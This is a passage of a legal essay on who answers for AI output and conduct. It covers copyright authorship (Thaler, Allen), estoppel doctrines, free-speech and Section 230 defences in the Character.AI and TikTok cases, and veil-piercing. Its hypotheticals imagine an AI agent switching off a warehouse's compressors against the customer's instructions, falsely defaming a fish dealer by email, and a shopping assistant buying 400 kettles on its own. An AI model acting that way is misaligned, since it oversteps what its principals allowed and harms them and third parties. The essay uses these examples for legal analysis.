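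In October 2025, his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked the Supreme Court in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether copyright can cover what an AI system produces "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. Thaler had thus gone back to describing his system as autonomous. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate wanted the Court to settle the issue, but the government's Solicitor General advised it not to take the case. The Court refused the case without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

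Neither the record rule nor waiver binds Thaler permanently. He could file a new application naming himself as the author, although the Copyright Office would still have his old ones on file. Knowingly misstating an important fact in such an application is also a federal crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

Thaler made the same argument about inventions, naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications, and lost in both the United States and Britain. The UK Supreme Court said in 2023 that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

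### Jason Allen and the AI as camera

Jason Allen makes that kind of claim about a picture. In 2022 he used Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts, to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He applied for a copyright that September, listing himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had been in the national news.

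According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen then told an examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four possible images, and he could choose one and ask for four variations on it. He continued until he had an image he found acceptable, then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He refused to disclose the prompts. The law firm Reed Smith reports that he cited confidentiality.

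The Office offered to register what Allen had added himself if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney had generated. He declined. The Office rejected his application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and he sued in September 2024.

Allen relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author of the image even though a camera had produced it, because he had chosen the pose, the costume and the light. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's argument that he likewise used prompts to realise a specific mental picture, and that copyright law does not restrict an author's tools. He adds that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone of copyrightable works". A company facing a negligence claim would argue nearly the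 reverse, that it is not responsible for results it could not foresee.

The Office replies that prompts only convey ideas, while copyright protects the expression of ideas. An art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts is not the painter. Midjourney starts from random noise and draws on its training data, and the Office thinks most of the picture comes from those two sources. The Office also thinks Allen's 600-odd attempts show how little control he had.

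The number of attempts is weak evidence of authorship. A portrait photographer may take hundreds of frames, keep one and still be its author, although the photographer decides each time what is in front of the lens. Allen's prompts would be better evidence because they would show how closely he specified the picture. But they are not in the Office's record, and the rule that kept Thaler from adding facts in court should also keep Allen from adding the prompts.

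Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, consider image generators a fairly easy case. Nobody can predict the exact image, but everyone knows the program will make one when prompted, and the user then selects, so the two roles stay distinct. Their harder example is a research agent that chooses its own sources, weighs them against each other and decides how to structure the report. They argue that nobody can then reliably say which parts came from the user and which from the AI. If so, a party that calls such an agent a tool in one place and autonomous in another may be partly right both times, which makes a clear contradiction harder to prove.

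Allen's case also matters to the victims of images made with Grok. xAI says that its users create those images, and a ruling that Allen is the author of his Midjourney image would lend some support to that claim. The Copyright Office's view that the program produces the expression is closer to Ashley St. Clair's claim that xAI itself creates Grok's images. Neither outcome in Allen's case would decide St. Clair's, because authorship and liability have different legal tests.

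William J. Martinez is the judge in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, according to Law360. The law firm McBrayer, in *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision seems to have followed. A ruling may have limited reach because, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes, the case does not concern the image models released since early 2025, some of which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

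### Four rules against changing position

Two versions of the Varnholt story show how estoppel works. Both take place outside California, where AB 316 would bar the autonomy defence anyway.

In one example, Varnholt advertises its agent as "autonomous" and tells customers to set a target and go home. When fish in a customer's warehouse thaws and diners fall ill, Varnholt tells the court that the agent is only a tool that did what the warehouse instructed.

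In the other, a power company sues Varnholt because the agent logged in to the company's website to read electricity prices. Varnholt answers that the agent is the customer's tool and does only what the customer asks. The court believes this and dismisses the suit. A year later, with the software unchanged, the fish thaws, and Varnholt tells a second court that the agent switched off the compressors by itself, against the customer's instructions.

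#### Judicial estoppel

Judicial estoppel prevents a party from winning in one court on one account of the facts and then relying on the opposite account in another. The leading American case is *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s the two states had argued over where their lobster fishermen could work. They agreed that the "Middle of the River", in a royal decree of 1740 about their border, meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Supreme Court entered a judgment on that basis. In 2000 New Hampshire claimed the whole river up to the Maine shore, which would have brought it a naval shipyard. The Court refused to let it change its position and named three factors that usually matter:

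- The later position is clearly inconsistent with the earlier one.
- The party persuaded a court to accept the earlier position, so accepting the later one would suggest that it had misled one of the two courts.
- The party would gain an unfair advantage from the change, or impose an unfair burden on its opponent.

The Court did not treat these as a rigid test, and it accepted that estoppel might not apply if a party's earlier position was an honest mistake.

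All three factors count against Varnholt after its victory over the power company. Its two accounts conflict, because software that never does anything the customer has not asked for cannot have cut the power against the customer's wishes. The first court accepted Varnholt's earlier account. If the second court accepted the new one, Varnholt would have escaped the power company's claim by blaming the customer and the diners' claim by blaming the software. The diners need not have known about the first case, because the rule exists to protect the courts.

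Judicial estoppel does not apply to the advertisements, because Varnholt never persuaded a court to accept them. It probably would not have stopped Thaler from changing his account either. The Copyright Office believed his account of the facts but refused registration because of it, so he had gained nothing from it. The record rule was more effective than judicial estoppel because it applies even to applicants who lose.

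#### Equitable estoppel

Equitable estoppel protects a person who relied on what someone else said. It requires a representation of fact, reasonable reliance on it, and harm as a result. Many courts, including California's, also require that the speaker knew the truth, that the speaker intended or appeared to intend the other person to act on the statement, and that the other person did not know the truth.

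The warehouse might be able to use this rule. Suppose it read the advertisement and stopped paying an engineer to watch the compressors at night. When Varnholt argues that the warehouse should have kept somebody on duty, the warehouse can reply that Varnholt told it nobody was needed. A court could then prevent Varnholt from denying that the agent was safe to leave alone. But the warehouse also signed user terms that call the agent "a tool" and make the customer responsible for it. Varnholt will say that a business that had signed those terms had no good reason to rely on a slogan.

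The diners cannot use the rule, because they had never heard of Varnholt when they ate the fish. The power company's later suit does not help them either, because they did nothing because of Varnholt's defence in that case.

Equitable estoppel also has a limited effect. Courts generally allow it as an answer to the other side's argument, not as a claim for money in its own right. A warehouse that wanted damages for the advertisement would sue for misrepresentation or breach of warranty. (Promissory estoppel, a related rule, can make someone keep a promise that another person relied on. It would help if Varnholt had promised to pay for spoiled food, but it has little to do with descriptions of how software works.)

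#### Quasi-estoppel

Some American states also recognise quasi-estoppel, which doesn't require reliance. It stops a party from taking a position inconsistent with one it has already benefited from, if the change would be grossly unfair. In *Mayer v. Mayer*, a North Carolina case from 1984, a man had helped a woman get a divorce in the Dominican Republic so that he could marry her. When their marriage failed and she asked for alimony, he argued that her divorce was invalid and that they had therefore never been married. The court barred him from challenging the divorce he had helped her get.

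Varnholt's advertisements helped it sell more software, so the warehouse could try this argument. Varnholt could again object that its terms with the warehouse differed from the advertisements. The diners' position is weaker because Varnholt gained nothing from them, and courts usually look for unfairness to the person complaining.

Quasi-estoppel is most useful where a case has ended in a settlement. If Varnholt had convinced the power company that the agent only follows instructions, and the company had dropped its suit in return for a small payment, judicial estoppel would usually fail because no court would have accepted Varnholt's account. New Hampshire's agreement with Maine was different because the Supreme Court had approved it. Varnholt would still have benefited from describing the agent as a tool, so if the power company sued again over the same software, the company could use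 quasi-estoppel to object if Varnholt then called it autonomous.

#### Approbating and reprobating

English courts have a similar rule that nobody may "approbate and reprobate", old Scottish terms for approving and rejecting. English judges often translate the phrase as "blowing hot and cold". Someone who accepts a legacy under a will, for example, cannot then reject the obligations that the will attaches to it. In *Express Newspapers v News (UK)* (1990), two newspapers had each copied an exclusive interview from the other. After the *Daily Express* won its claim for breach of copyright, the judge did not allow it to defend its own copying with arguments it had just opposed.

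The party must have clearly chosen one of two positions and later acted inconsistently with that choice. Usually it has also gained something from the choice, such as a ruling in its favour, but this is not essential.

The rule is unlikely to cover an advertisement, because a company that praises its product is not choosing between legal positions. Varnholt's successful defence against the power company is the sort of choice it does cover. It is less clear that the diners could rely on the rule, since most of the English cases involve a party taking inconsistent positions against the same opponent. An English judge who was unwilling to extend the rule could still treat Varnholt's change of story as an abuse of the court's process.

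| | Advertises autonomy, then pleads "tool" | Wins a case on "tool", then pleads autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Judicial estoppel** | No, because no court accepted the advertisement | Probably, if the two accounts conflict on the facts |
| **Equitable estoppel** | Perhaps for the warehouse, if it reasonably relied on the advertisement | No, because the diners did not rely on the first defence |
| **Quasi-estoppel** | Perhaps for the warehouse, in some states | Perhaps, in some states, and mainly for the earlier opponent |
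| **Approbating and reprobating** | Unlikely | Likely for the earlier opponent, uncertain for the diners |

### What advertising is good for

The diners can still show the advertisement to the jury, because American courts generally let one side use the other's own statements as evidence against it. Varnholt may answer that evidence, which it could not do if it were estopped. Its marketing director could testify that "go home" was a figure of speech, or that the advertisement described a newer version of the agent, and the jury would decide whom to believe.

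A statement in a formal pleading has more force than one in an advertisement. If Varnholt admits in its written answer to the lawsuit that the agent set the cooling schedule without human approval, that fact is settled for the rest of the case unless the judge lets Varnholt withdraw the admission. Thaler's words on the copyright form had a comparable effect because the Copyright Office had to base a decision on them, whereas nobody has to base a decision on an advertisement.

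Specific advertisements also prove more than vague ones. "The smartest cold store in the world" is puffery, or praise too vague to test. "Set a target and go home" is specific enough to show that Varnholt expected customers to leave the agent unattended. That helps the diners establish that the harm was foreseeable and weakens any argument that the warehouse should have been watching. The diners can use the slogan this way without showing that Varnholt contradicted itself, and injured people have made similar use of Tesla's advertising for its driver-assistance software.

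### Objections to relying on estoppel

The American federal rules of procedure let a party plead as many defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". The Texas trial lawyer Richard Haynes liked to explain this with a man accused of owning a dog that bit someone. The man answers that his dog doesn't bite, that it was tied up that night, that nobody was bitten, and that he has no dog. Varnholt could similarly plead that the compressors failed mechanically, that if the agent switched them off, it was following the warehouse's instructions, and that if it wasn't following instructions, nobody could have foreseen what it did.

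This freedom is justified because Varnholt may not yet know what happened in the warehouse when it files its answer, and a rule that made it choose then would punish it for guessing wrong. Its lawyers must still have reasonable grounds for each version. Judicial estoppel does not apply because no court has yet accepted any version, and in the end Varnholt can win on only one.

Thaler could also have argued in the alternative, telling the Copyright Office that the Creativity Machine was the author but that, if the law required a human author, he qualified because of the instructions he had given it. That would have preserved the argument he later lost. It might also have ruined his test case, because the Office could then have considered his contribution without deciding whether a machine can be an author.

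Estoppel also binds parties to statements of fact more readily than to legal arguments, and calling a system a "tool" is often a legal argument. The Fourth and Tenth Circuits mostly confine judicial estoppel to facts, while the Ninth has also applied it to legal positions. *New Hampshire v. Maine*, which applied judicial estoppel, was itself largely about the meaning of four words in a decree. But even a court that applies the rule to legal positions requires the two positions to actually conflict, and whether software is a tool under one statute, whether it caused harm under another, and whether a chatbot's output is protected speech are separate legal questions.

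Perplexity's case shows the difficulty of holding a company to its earlier account. Suppose its shopping assistant buys a customer 400 kettles, and Perplexity says the assistant acted by itself. That would not contradict the Ninth Circuit's ruling that the assistant is a tool under an anti-hacking law. Perplexity would have more trouble denying the facts that helped it win, such as that the assistant ran on the user's own computer. Even then, it could argue that the Ninth Circuit had only lifted a temporary order, although some courts accept a preliminary ruling as enough of a success for judicial estoppel.

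Holding a company to its earlier account is also harder when its opponent is new. People injured by AI agents are often strangers to the company, so they have rarely relied on anything it said. Collateral estoppel binds a party to an earlier court's finding rather than to its own statement, and American courts often let someone who was not part of the earlier case use it. But they normally allow this only against a party that lost on the point, so it would be hard to use against Varnholt, which won.

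Estoppel can also leave a court with the wrong facts. Varnholt's earlier account was that its agent does only what the customer asks. If the agent in fact acted against the customer's instructions, and judicial estoppel bars Varnholt from saying so, the warehouse may suffer because the earlier account stands. The diners have a good claim that Varnholt shouldn't benefit from both accounts, but the warehouse took no part in the power company's suit and could fairly object to being bound by the first one. A sensible judge would stop Varnholt from using the autonomy defence but would let the warehouse prove what the agent actually did.

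Estoppel does not constrain a company that never changes its account. xAI has described Grok as a tool in one case after another, and a developer that tells every court that its customers are responsible for its software will satisfy all four rules. Courts must use the law of negligence or product liability to decide whether that description is right.

### Patent law's stricter rule

American patent law has a consistency rule that does not depend on an earlier case, a benefit or anyone's reliance. A court must give a patent claim the same meaning when it decides whether the claim is infringed and whether it is valid. Claims are the sentences in a patent that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Somebody infringes a claim by making a product with every element listed in it, and the claim is invalid if a single earlier product already had every element, because the invention was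 then not new. The Supreme Court wrote in 1889, "That which infringes, if later, would anticipate, if earlier."

Suppose Varnholt has a patent on "a controller that changes a cooling schedule without human instruction" and sues a rival whose controller follows a fixed table, cooling less whenever electricity costs more than a set price. To win, Varnholt must argue that its claim covers any controller that changes the cooling without human instruction. But a thermostat from 1995 also does that, so the patent is invalid on that reading. If Varnholt instead says that the claim covers only controllers that work out a schedule for themselves, the patent might survive, but the rival would not infringe it.

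Amazon ran into this problem long before its dispute with Perplexity. It owned a patent on ordering goods online with a single click and had won a temporary order against the bookseller Barnes & Noble. To challenge the patent, Barnes & Noble pointed to older systems, including a CompuServe service that sold stock charts online. In 2001 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that Amazon's claims must have the same meaning when compared with the older systems as when compared with Barnes & Noble's site. The judges repeated an old warning that nobody may twist a patent like "a nose of wax", reading it one way to defend its validity and another way to prove infringement. The court found serious doubt about the patent's validity and lifted the order.

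This rule is stricter than estoppel because it covers validity and infringement within a single lawsuit and applies to the meaning of a patent claim, which is a point of law for the judge. It also binds the accused company, and it allows alternative pleading. Varnholt's rival may argue both that the patent is invalid if the claim is broad and that there is no infringement if it is narrow, which English patent lawyers call a squeeze. Both sides can argue as many alternatives as they like, but the judge must choose one meaning and apply it throughout.

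Patent law has its own form of estoppel, which is closer to what happened to Thaler. Say the patent examiner objects to Varnholt's claim because of the 1995 thermostat, and Varnholt adds the words "using live electricity prices" to get its patent. Varnholt generally cannot later argue that a controller using weather forecasts is close enough to infringe. The rival does not have to show that it read the file or relied on it. Foreseeability matters here too, because the rule does not cover substitutes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when the applicant narrowed the claim.

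A judge could not simply apply the patent rule to descriptions of AI systems, because a patent claim is one fixed text used both to win the right and to enforce it. Varnholt has described its agent in advertisements, user terms, a letter to an inspector and several court filings, and none of these defines both what Varnholt may claim from the agent's work and what it must pay for.

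## Free speech and responsibility: Character.AI and TikTok

In August 2024 a federal appeals court applied something like the patent rule to social media. The Supreme Court had recently recognised that choosing what to show people can be speech protected by the US Constitution. The appeals court concluded that such choices are also the platform's own speech when a bereaved mother sues over them. The problem is harder with chatbots, because it is less clear whose speech a chatbot's answer is.

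### Why a company wants its chatbot's words to be speech

The First Amendment stops American governments, including courts that award damages, from punishing most speech. If an AI company persuades a judge that its chatbot's output is protected speech, it may get a lawsuit dismissed before it has to hand over any documents. It can also challenge laws that restrict its product, as xAI is doing in Minnesota. The protection has exceptions, including defamation (damaging false statements about someone) and incitement.

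But speech usually has a speaker, and speakers can be liable for what they say. Suppose Varnholt's refrigeration agent emails a dozen restaurants and falsely tells them that a fish dealer sold spoiled cod. Varnholt would ideally want the email to be protected as speech without being treated as its speaker. But if it calls the email its own speech, the dealer knows whom to sue for defamation, and if it says the email is nobody's speech, it has a much weaker claim to constitutional protection.

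### The suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people chat with "Characters", chatbots that play celebrities, fictional people and sometimes therapists. Two engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 to found Character Technologies, the company that makes the app.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out his mother's account of what followed, which it had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was the cause. His parents took away his phone in February 2024.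 Five days later he found it and told the Character that he could "come home" to her right away. The Character urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Google had supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She complained about both what the Characters said to her son and the app's design. The app did not check users' ages or let them report problems, and its Characters said "Uhm", appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people.

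The complaint also quotes a concern that Google employees had raised about an earlier chatbot. They worried that people tend to read fluent text as a message from someone with "accountability for what is said", which a chatbot does not have.

### A right to hear the chatbot

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, and AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes its two main arguments. First, the company argued that courts had long rejected suits blaming the media for a death. According to Courthouse News, it cited cases about the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". Second, it argued that Garcia's suit would restrict the right of the app's users to receive speech.

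The right to receive speech does not depend on the speaker having any rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send the Post Office a card before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had a constitutional right to send it.

A company that argues from its listeners' rights does not have to say that the words are its own. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, the law professor Eric Goldman says this would appeal to Character Technologies because it could still deny having published anything if someone later sued it for defamation. Goldman compares the argument to a sentence in the passive voice, in which content gets created by nobody in particular.

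The argument holds up under the test for real inconsistency. "Our users have a right to read this" and "we did not write this" concern different questions and can both be true, so judicial estoppel would not apply.

The company's other argument fits less well with a denial of authorship. The defendant in the Dungeons & Dragons case had published the game, so a company that asks for the same protection is comparing itself to a publisher. It would sound less convincing if it then told another court that it publishes nothing. The comparison would still be a poor basis for estoppel, because it is an analogy and not a statement of fact.

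The argument from listeners' rights is also incomplete, because those rights apply only if what listeners receive is speech. A company that will not say who is speaking has trouble explaining why its chatbot's output is speech. Relying on listeners' rights also seemed grim in a case about a listener who had died. Goldman, who thinks the company should have won on free speech grounds, writes that this made him "extremely uncomfortable".

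### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway decided on 21 May 2025 that Character.AI could rely on its users' free speech rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the seller could not serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The defendants had compared the Characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted to know in what way they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas, through plot, dialogue and music, and she thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots.)

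Her main guide was Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett imagined two platforms. One writes an algorithm to delete posts that support a particular position, so the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. The other tells an AI system to delete whatever is "hateful" and leaves it to determine what that means. Barrett wondered whether any human had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second platform.

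If that is right, calling a system autonomous weakens its maker's claim to free speech protection. The less people control what the system says, the harder it is to find a person expressing something through it. To get that protection, Character Technologies would have had to show how its staff shaped what the Characters said. That evidence would also have helped Garcia, who blamed the staff for making the Characters seem human.

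The ruling on speech drew heavy criticism. Goldman objects that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the real question was whose speech it was. The free-speech group FIRE asked for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which argues that Conway overlooked the "full array of rights-holders". The critics have a point about censorship. If Florida banned chatbots from discussing abortion, the ban would restrict what people can read, whether a person or a machine wrote the answers. But a right against censorship does not determine whether a company must pay for designing an app carelessly, and Conway could have said so without doubting that the words were speech.

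#### The app as a product

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, but Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims came from defects in its design rather than from the ideas in it. She drew on a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a judge had treated its app as a product because the app's design had allegedly distracted a driver.

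Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction is clear enough for some of Garcia's complaints, since an app can check a user's age without changing what its chatbots say. It is much less clear for the chatbots' human mannerisms, because saying "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the conversation.

On negligence, Conway held that the defendants had a duty of care because, as Garcia alleged, they had released an app whose risks they could foresee and control. The duty applied even though nobody at the company had chosen the chatbot's last words to Sewell. Conway also noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, though according to Goldman nobody seems to have argued that it was.

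Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. Google stayed in the case on claims that it had made a component of the product and had helped a company it knew was distributing a defective product. Garcia argued that the court had jurisdiction over the founders because they were the company's alter ego. Conway postponed ruling on this to give Garcia time to gather evidence.

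#### How the case ended

A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Several other families settled too. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

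No jury heard the evidence, and Conway never had to return to the question she had left open. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows other plaintiffs that a suit over a chatbot's conversations can get past a free-speech defence at the first stage, which may be enough to make a company consider settling.

### Section 230 and other people's words

Social media companies have a second defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 after two lawsuits over users' posts. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an early online service that did not review posts on its forums, like a library, so it would be liable for a defamatory post only if it knew or should have known about it. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy like a newspaper, liable for any defamatory post, because Prodigy screened messages to keep its service suitable for families. Under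 these rulings, a company could reduce its liability by not looking at what its users wrote.

Congress wanted companies to be able to remove offensive material without becoming liable for everything they left up. So under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a lie about the fish dealer, the dealer can sue the user but not the platform.

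The Act protects a platform only for information provided by "another" content provider, so a platform has no protection for content that it provides itself. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Within that limit, most courts have read the protection broadly, so that it covers the decisions publishers usually make, such as whether to run, withdraw or delay an item. When the Act passed in 1996, few people had to ask whether it also covered software that picks different videos for each user.

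### How *Anderson v. TikTok* tied a right to a responsibility

When Nylah Anderson was ten, TikTok recommended a video to her of the "Blackout Challenge," which dares people to make themselves pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued, alleging that TikTok knew about the challenge and kept promoting it to children. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230 because other users had made the videos.

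The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), revived it on the strength of *Moody*. That case concerned state laws that limited how platforms could remove or rank posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that the laws violated the platforms' freedom of speech. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion agreed that a platform expresses something of its own when it decides which posts to include and how to arrange them. The Third Circuit reasoned as follows:

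1. Section 230 protects a platform only against claims over what somebody else said.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is itself speaking.
3. TikTok's recommendation to Nylah was therefore TikTok's own speech.
4. Her mother was suing over that recommendation, so Section 230 did not bar her claim.

The court also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it might cost them money. Thomas was objecting to inconsistency, but the ruling, unlike estoppel, does not depend on anything TikTok had said before. The responsibility came from how the law classifies a recommendation, so it would apply even to a company that had never claimed First Amendment protection, and TikTok had not claimed it in this case. The Federalist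 Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the free-speech logic of *Moody* as a boomerang.

The ruling has limits. TikTok conceded that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was like the ones in *Moody*. The judges suggested that the answer might be different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it, since TikTok would then have looked more like a repository of other people's videos. They also did not decide whether TikTok was liable, so Anderson still had to prove negligence or a defective product.

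### Objections to *Anderson*

A newspaper makes an expressive choice when it prints a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote the letter. In the same way, a recommendation can be TikTok's own expression while the video remains somebody else's information. *Moody* was about whether choosing what to show is expression, while Section 230 is about whose information is shown, so *Moody* does not settle the Section 230 question. The Third Circuit's best reply is that Anderson was suing over the recommendation, but the recommendation was dangerous only because of the video in it.

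Judge Paul Matey, on the same panel, would have let most of the case go ahead but warned against a "confusing commingling of statutory and constitutional language". He would have returned to the distinction between publishers and distributors. On his reading, Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute and recommend them once it knew they were killing children. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, also accepts the result but doubts the court's reasoning. Matey's approach seems sounder because it depends on what the company knew and did, but courts have mostly rejected it since 1997.

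Another objection is that *Anderson* brings back the problem Congress tried to solve. Prodigy became liable because it selected what its users could see, and under *Anderson* a platform also loses protection by selecting. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* calls this "a new moderator's dilemma". A platform might avoid this dilemma with an algorithm that responds only to what each user clicks on, because *Moody* and *Anderson* did not rule on such algorithms. But a feed that follows a ten-year-old's clicks could be just as dangerous as one that reflects editorial judgment.

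The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, raised a further objection in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), which arose from a racist gunman's killing of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and relatives of the dead argued that social media algorithms had addicted him and fed him extremist posts. The court voted three to two to dismiss the claims against the platforms under Section 230. The majority added that even if *Anderson* were right and the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect those recommendations. It called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the platforms' favour.

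If that were true, the speech right would cancel nearly all the responsibility that *Anderson* attaches to it. But the opinion is somewhat inconsistent, because it also warns that under *Anderson* platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they recommended. That could not happen if the First Amendment always protected them. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights and still lose defamation suits. A platform without Section 230 would be in the same position, with strong protection against many claims and much less against some others.

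### What other courts have done

Few courts have followed the Third Circuit. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a suit against Facebook by the daughter of a pastor whom a white supremacist murdered in his Charleston church. It held that publishers sort other people's content, and that a newspaper doesn't stop being a publisher because it picks front-page stories to attract readers. Goldman, in the same blog's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, calls the decision flatly inconsistent with *Anderson*. One judge partly dissented, because she thought Facebook's suggestions of groups and people to its users were its own speech.

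The Supreme Court could have resolved the disagreement, but TikTok dropped its appeal in *Anderson*. In October 2025 the justices declined to hear the Charleston case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). For now, a platform's protection depends partly on where the plaintiff can sue.

In the Buffalo case, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposed a compromise to New York's highest court, described on the institute's page on *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 would protect recommendations unless the platform contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, beyond spreading it. A platform would therefore be protected if it promoted a libellous post, but not if it helped to write it.

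On 23 November 2026 the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, as Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. It mostly avoided Section 230 and, for Meta, Google and Reddit, relied on causation. The majority held that the gunman's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". In California, AB 316 stops companies from arguing that an AI system was an independent cause of this kind. The argument is much stronger in the New York case, where the judges applied it to a person who had planned a massacre.

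The majority limited its reasoning to a case in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the killer, who then harmed the plaintiffs. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) concludes that every legal theory remains open to users who say a platform harmed them directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that she had little doubt such a user could connect a platform's design to damage to their mental health. Garcia's suit was of that kind because the person who died had used the app.

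### Who provides a chatbot's words?

In *Garcia*, the court applied part of *Moody* to chatbots, but only to decide whether their output was speech. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the claim that the app was not a product. Whether a company can also use Section 230 depends on whom it names as the source of the chatbot's words.

| Who provided the words? | The company's free-speech argument | Protection under Section 230 |
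|---|---|---|
| **The company** | It has its own right to speak | None, because the words are not another's |
| **The user** | It can try to assert the user's right | Possible, unless the company helped create the words |
| **Nobody** | It can rely only on people's right to receive them | Doubtful, because a provider must be a "person or entity" |

The court in *Anderson* relied on *Moody* because other people had made TikTok's videos. A lawsuit over a chatbot may not need to rely on *Moody*. When a chatbot composes a new sentence, the company can't point to an outside author. The company has a better argument if the chatbot repeats a sentence from somebody's website word for word, because the chatbot is then acting more like a search engine.

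xAI's position corresponds to the second row. Even if a court agreed that users create Grok's images, the words "in part" would be a problem for xAI. A user who types "Remove her clothes" provides the idea, but Grok produces the picture. Two parties can both be providers of the same content, and a company that is one of them has no protection under Section 230. Ashley St. Clair therefore does not have to prove that the users contributed nothing. She needs to show only that xAI was responsible for part of the creation.

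OpenAI is now using a free-speech defence against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which her husband died. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

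OpenAI's two arguments are compatible, since a company can have a right to speak to someone whose plans it does not know. Like the platforms in the Buffalo case, it could also argue that the gunman's crime was an independent cause. But those platforms had only shown the Buffalo gunman other people's posts. If the widow is right, ChatGPT answered questions from the gunman in her case while he was planning his attack.

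## Reaching the owners: veil-piercing and the Missouri and Ohio AI bills

Megan Garcia also tried to bring Character Technologies' two founders before the Florida court by arguing that they were the company's alter ego. She settled before the judge ruled on that argument, which comes from the law of veil-piercing. Veil-piercing lets a court make owners pay a company's debts. It addresses owners who change position much as AI companies do, treating the company's earnings as their own but its debts as the company's alone. Legislators in Missouri and Ohio have proposed veil-piercing rules for AI.

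### Separate legal personality and its exceptions

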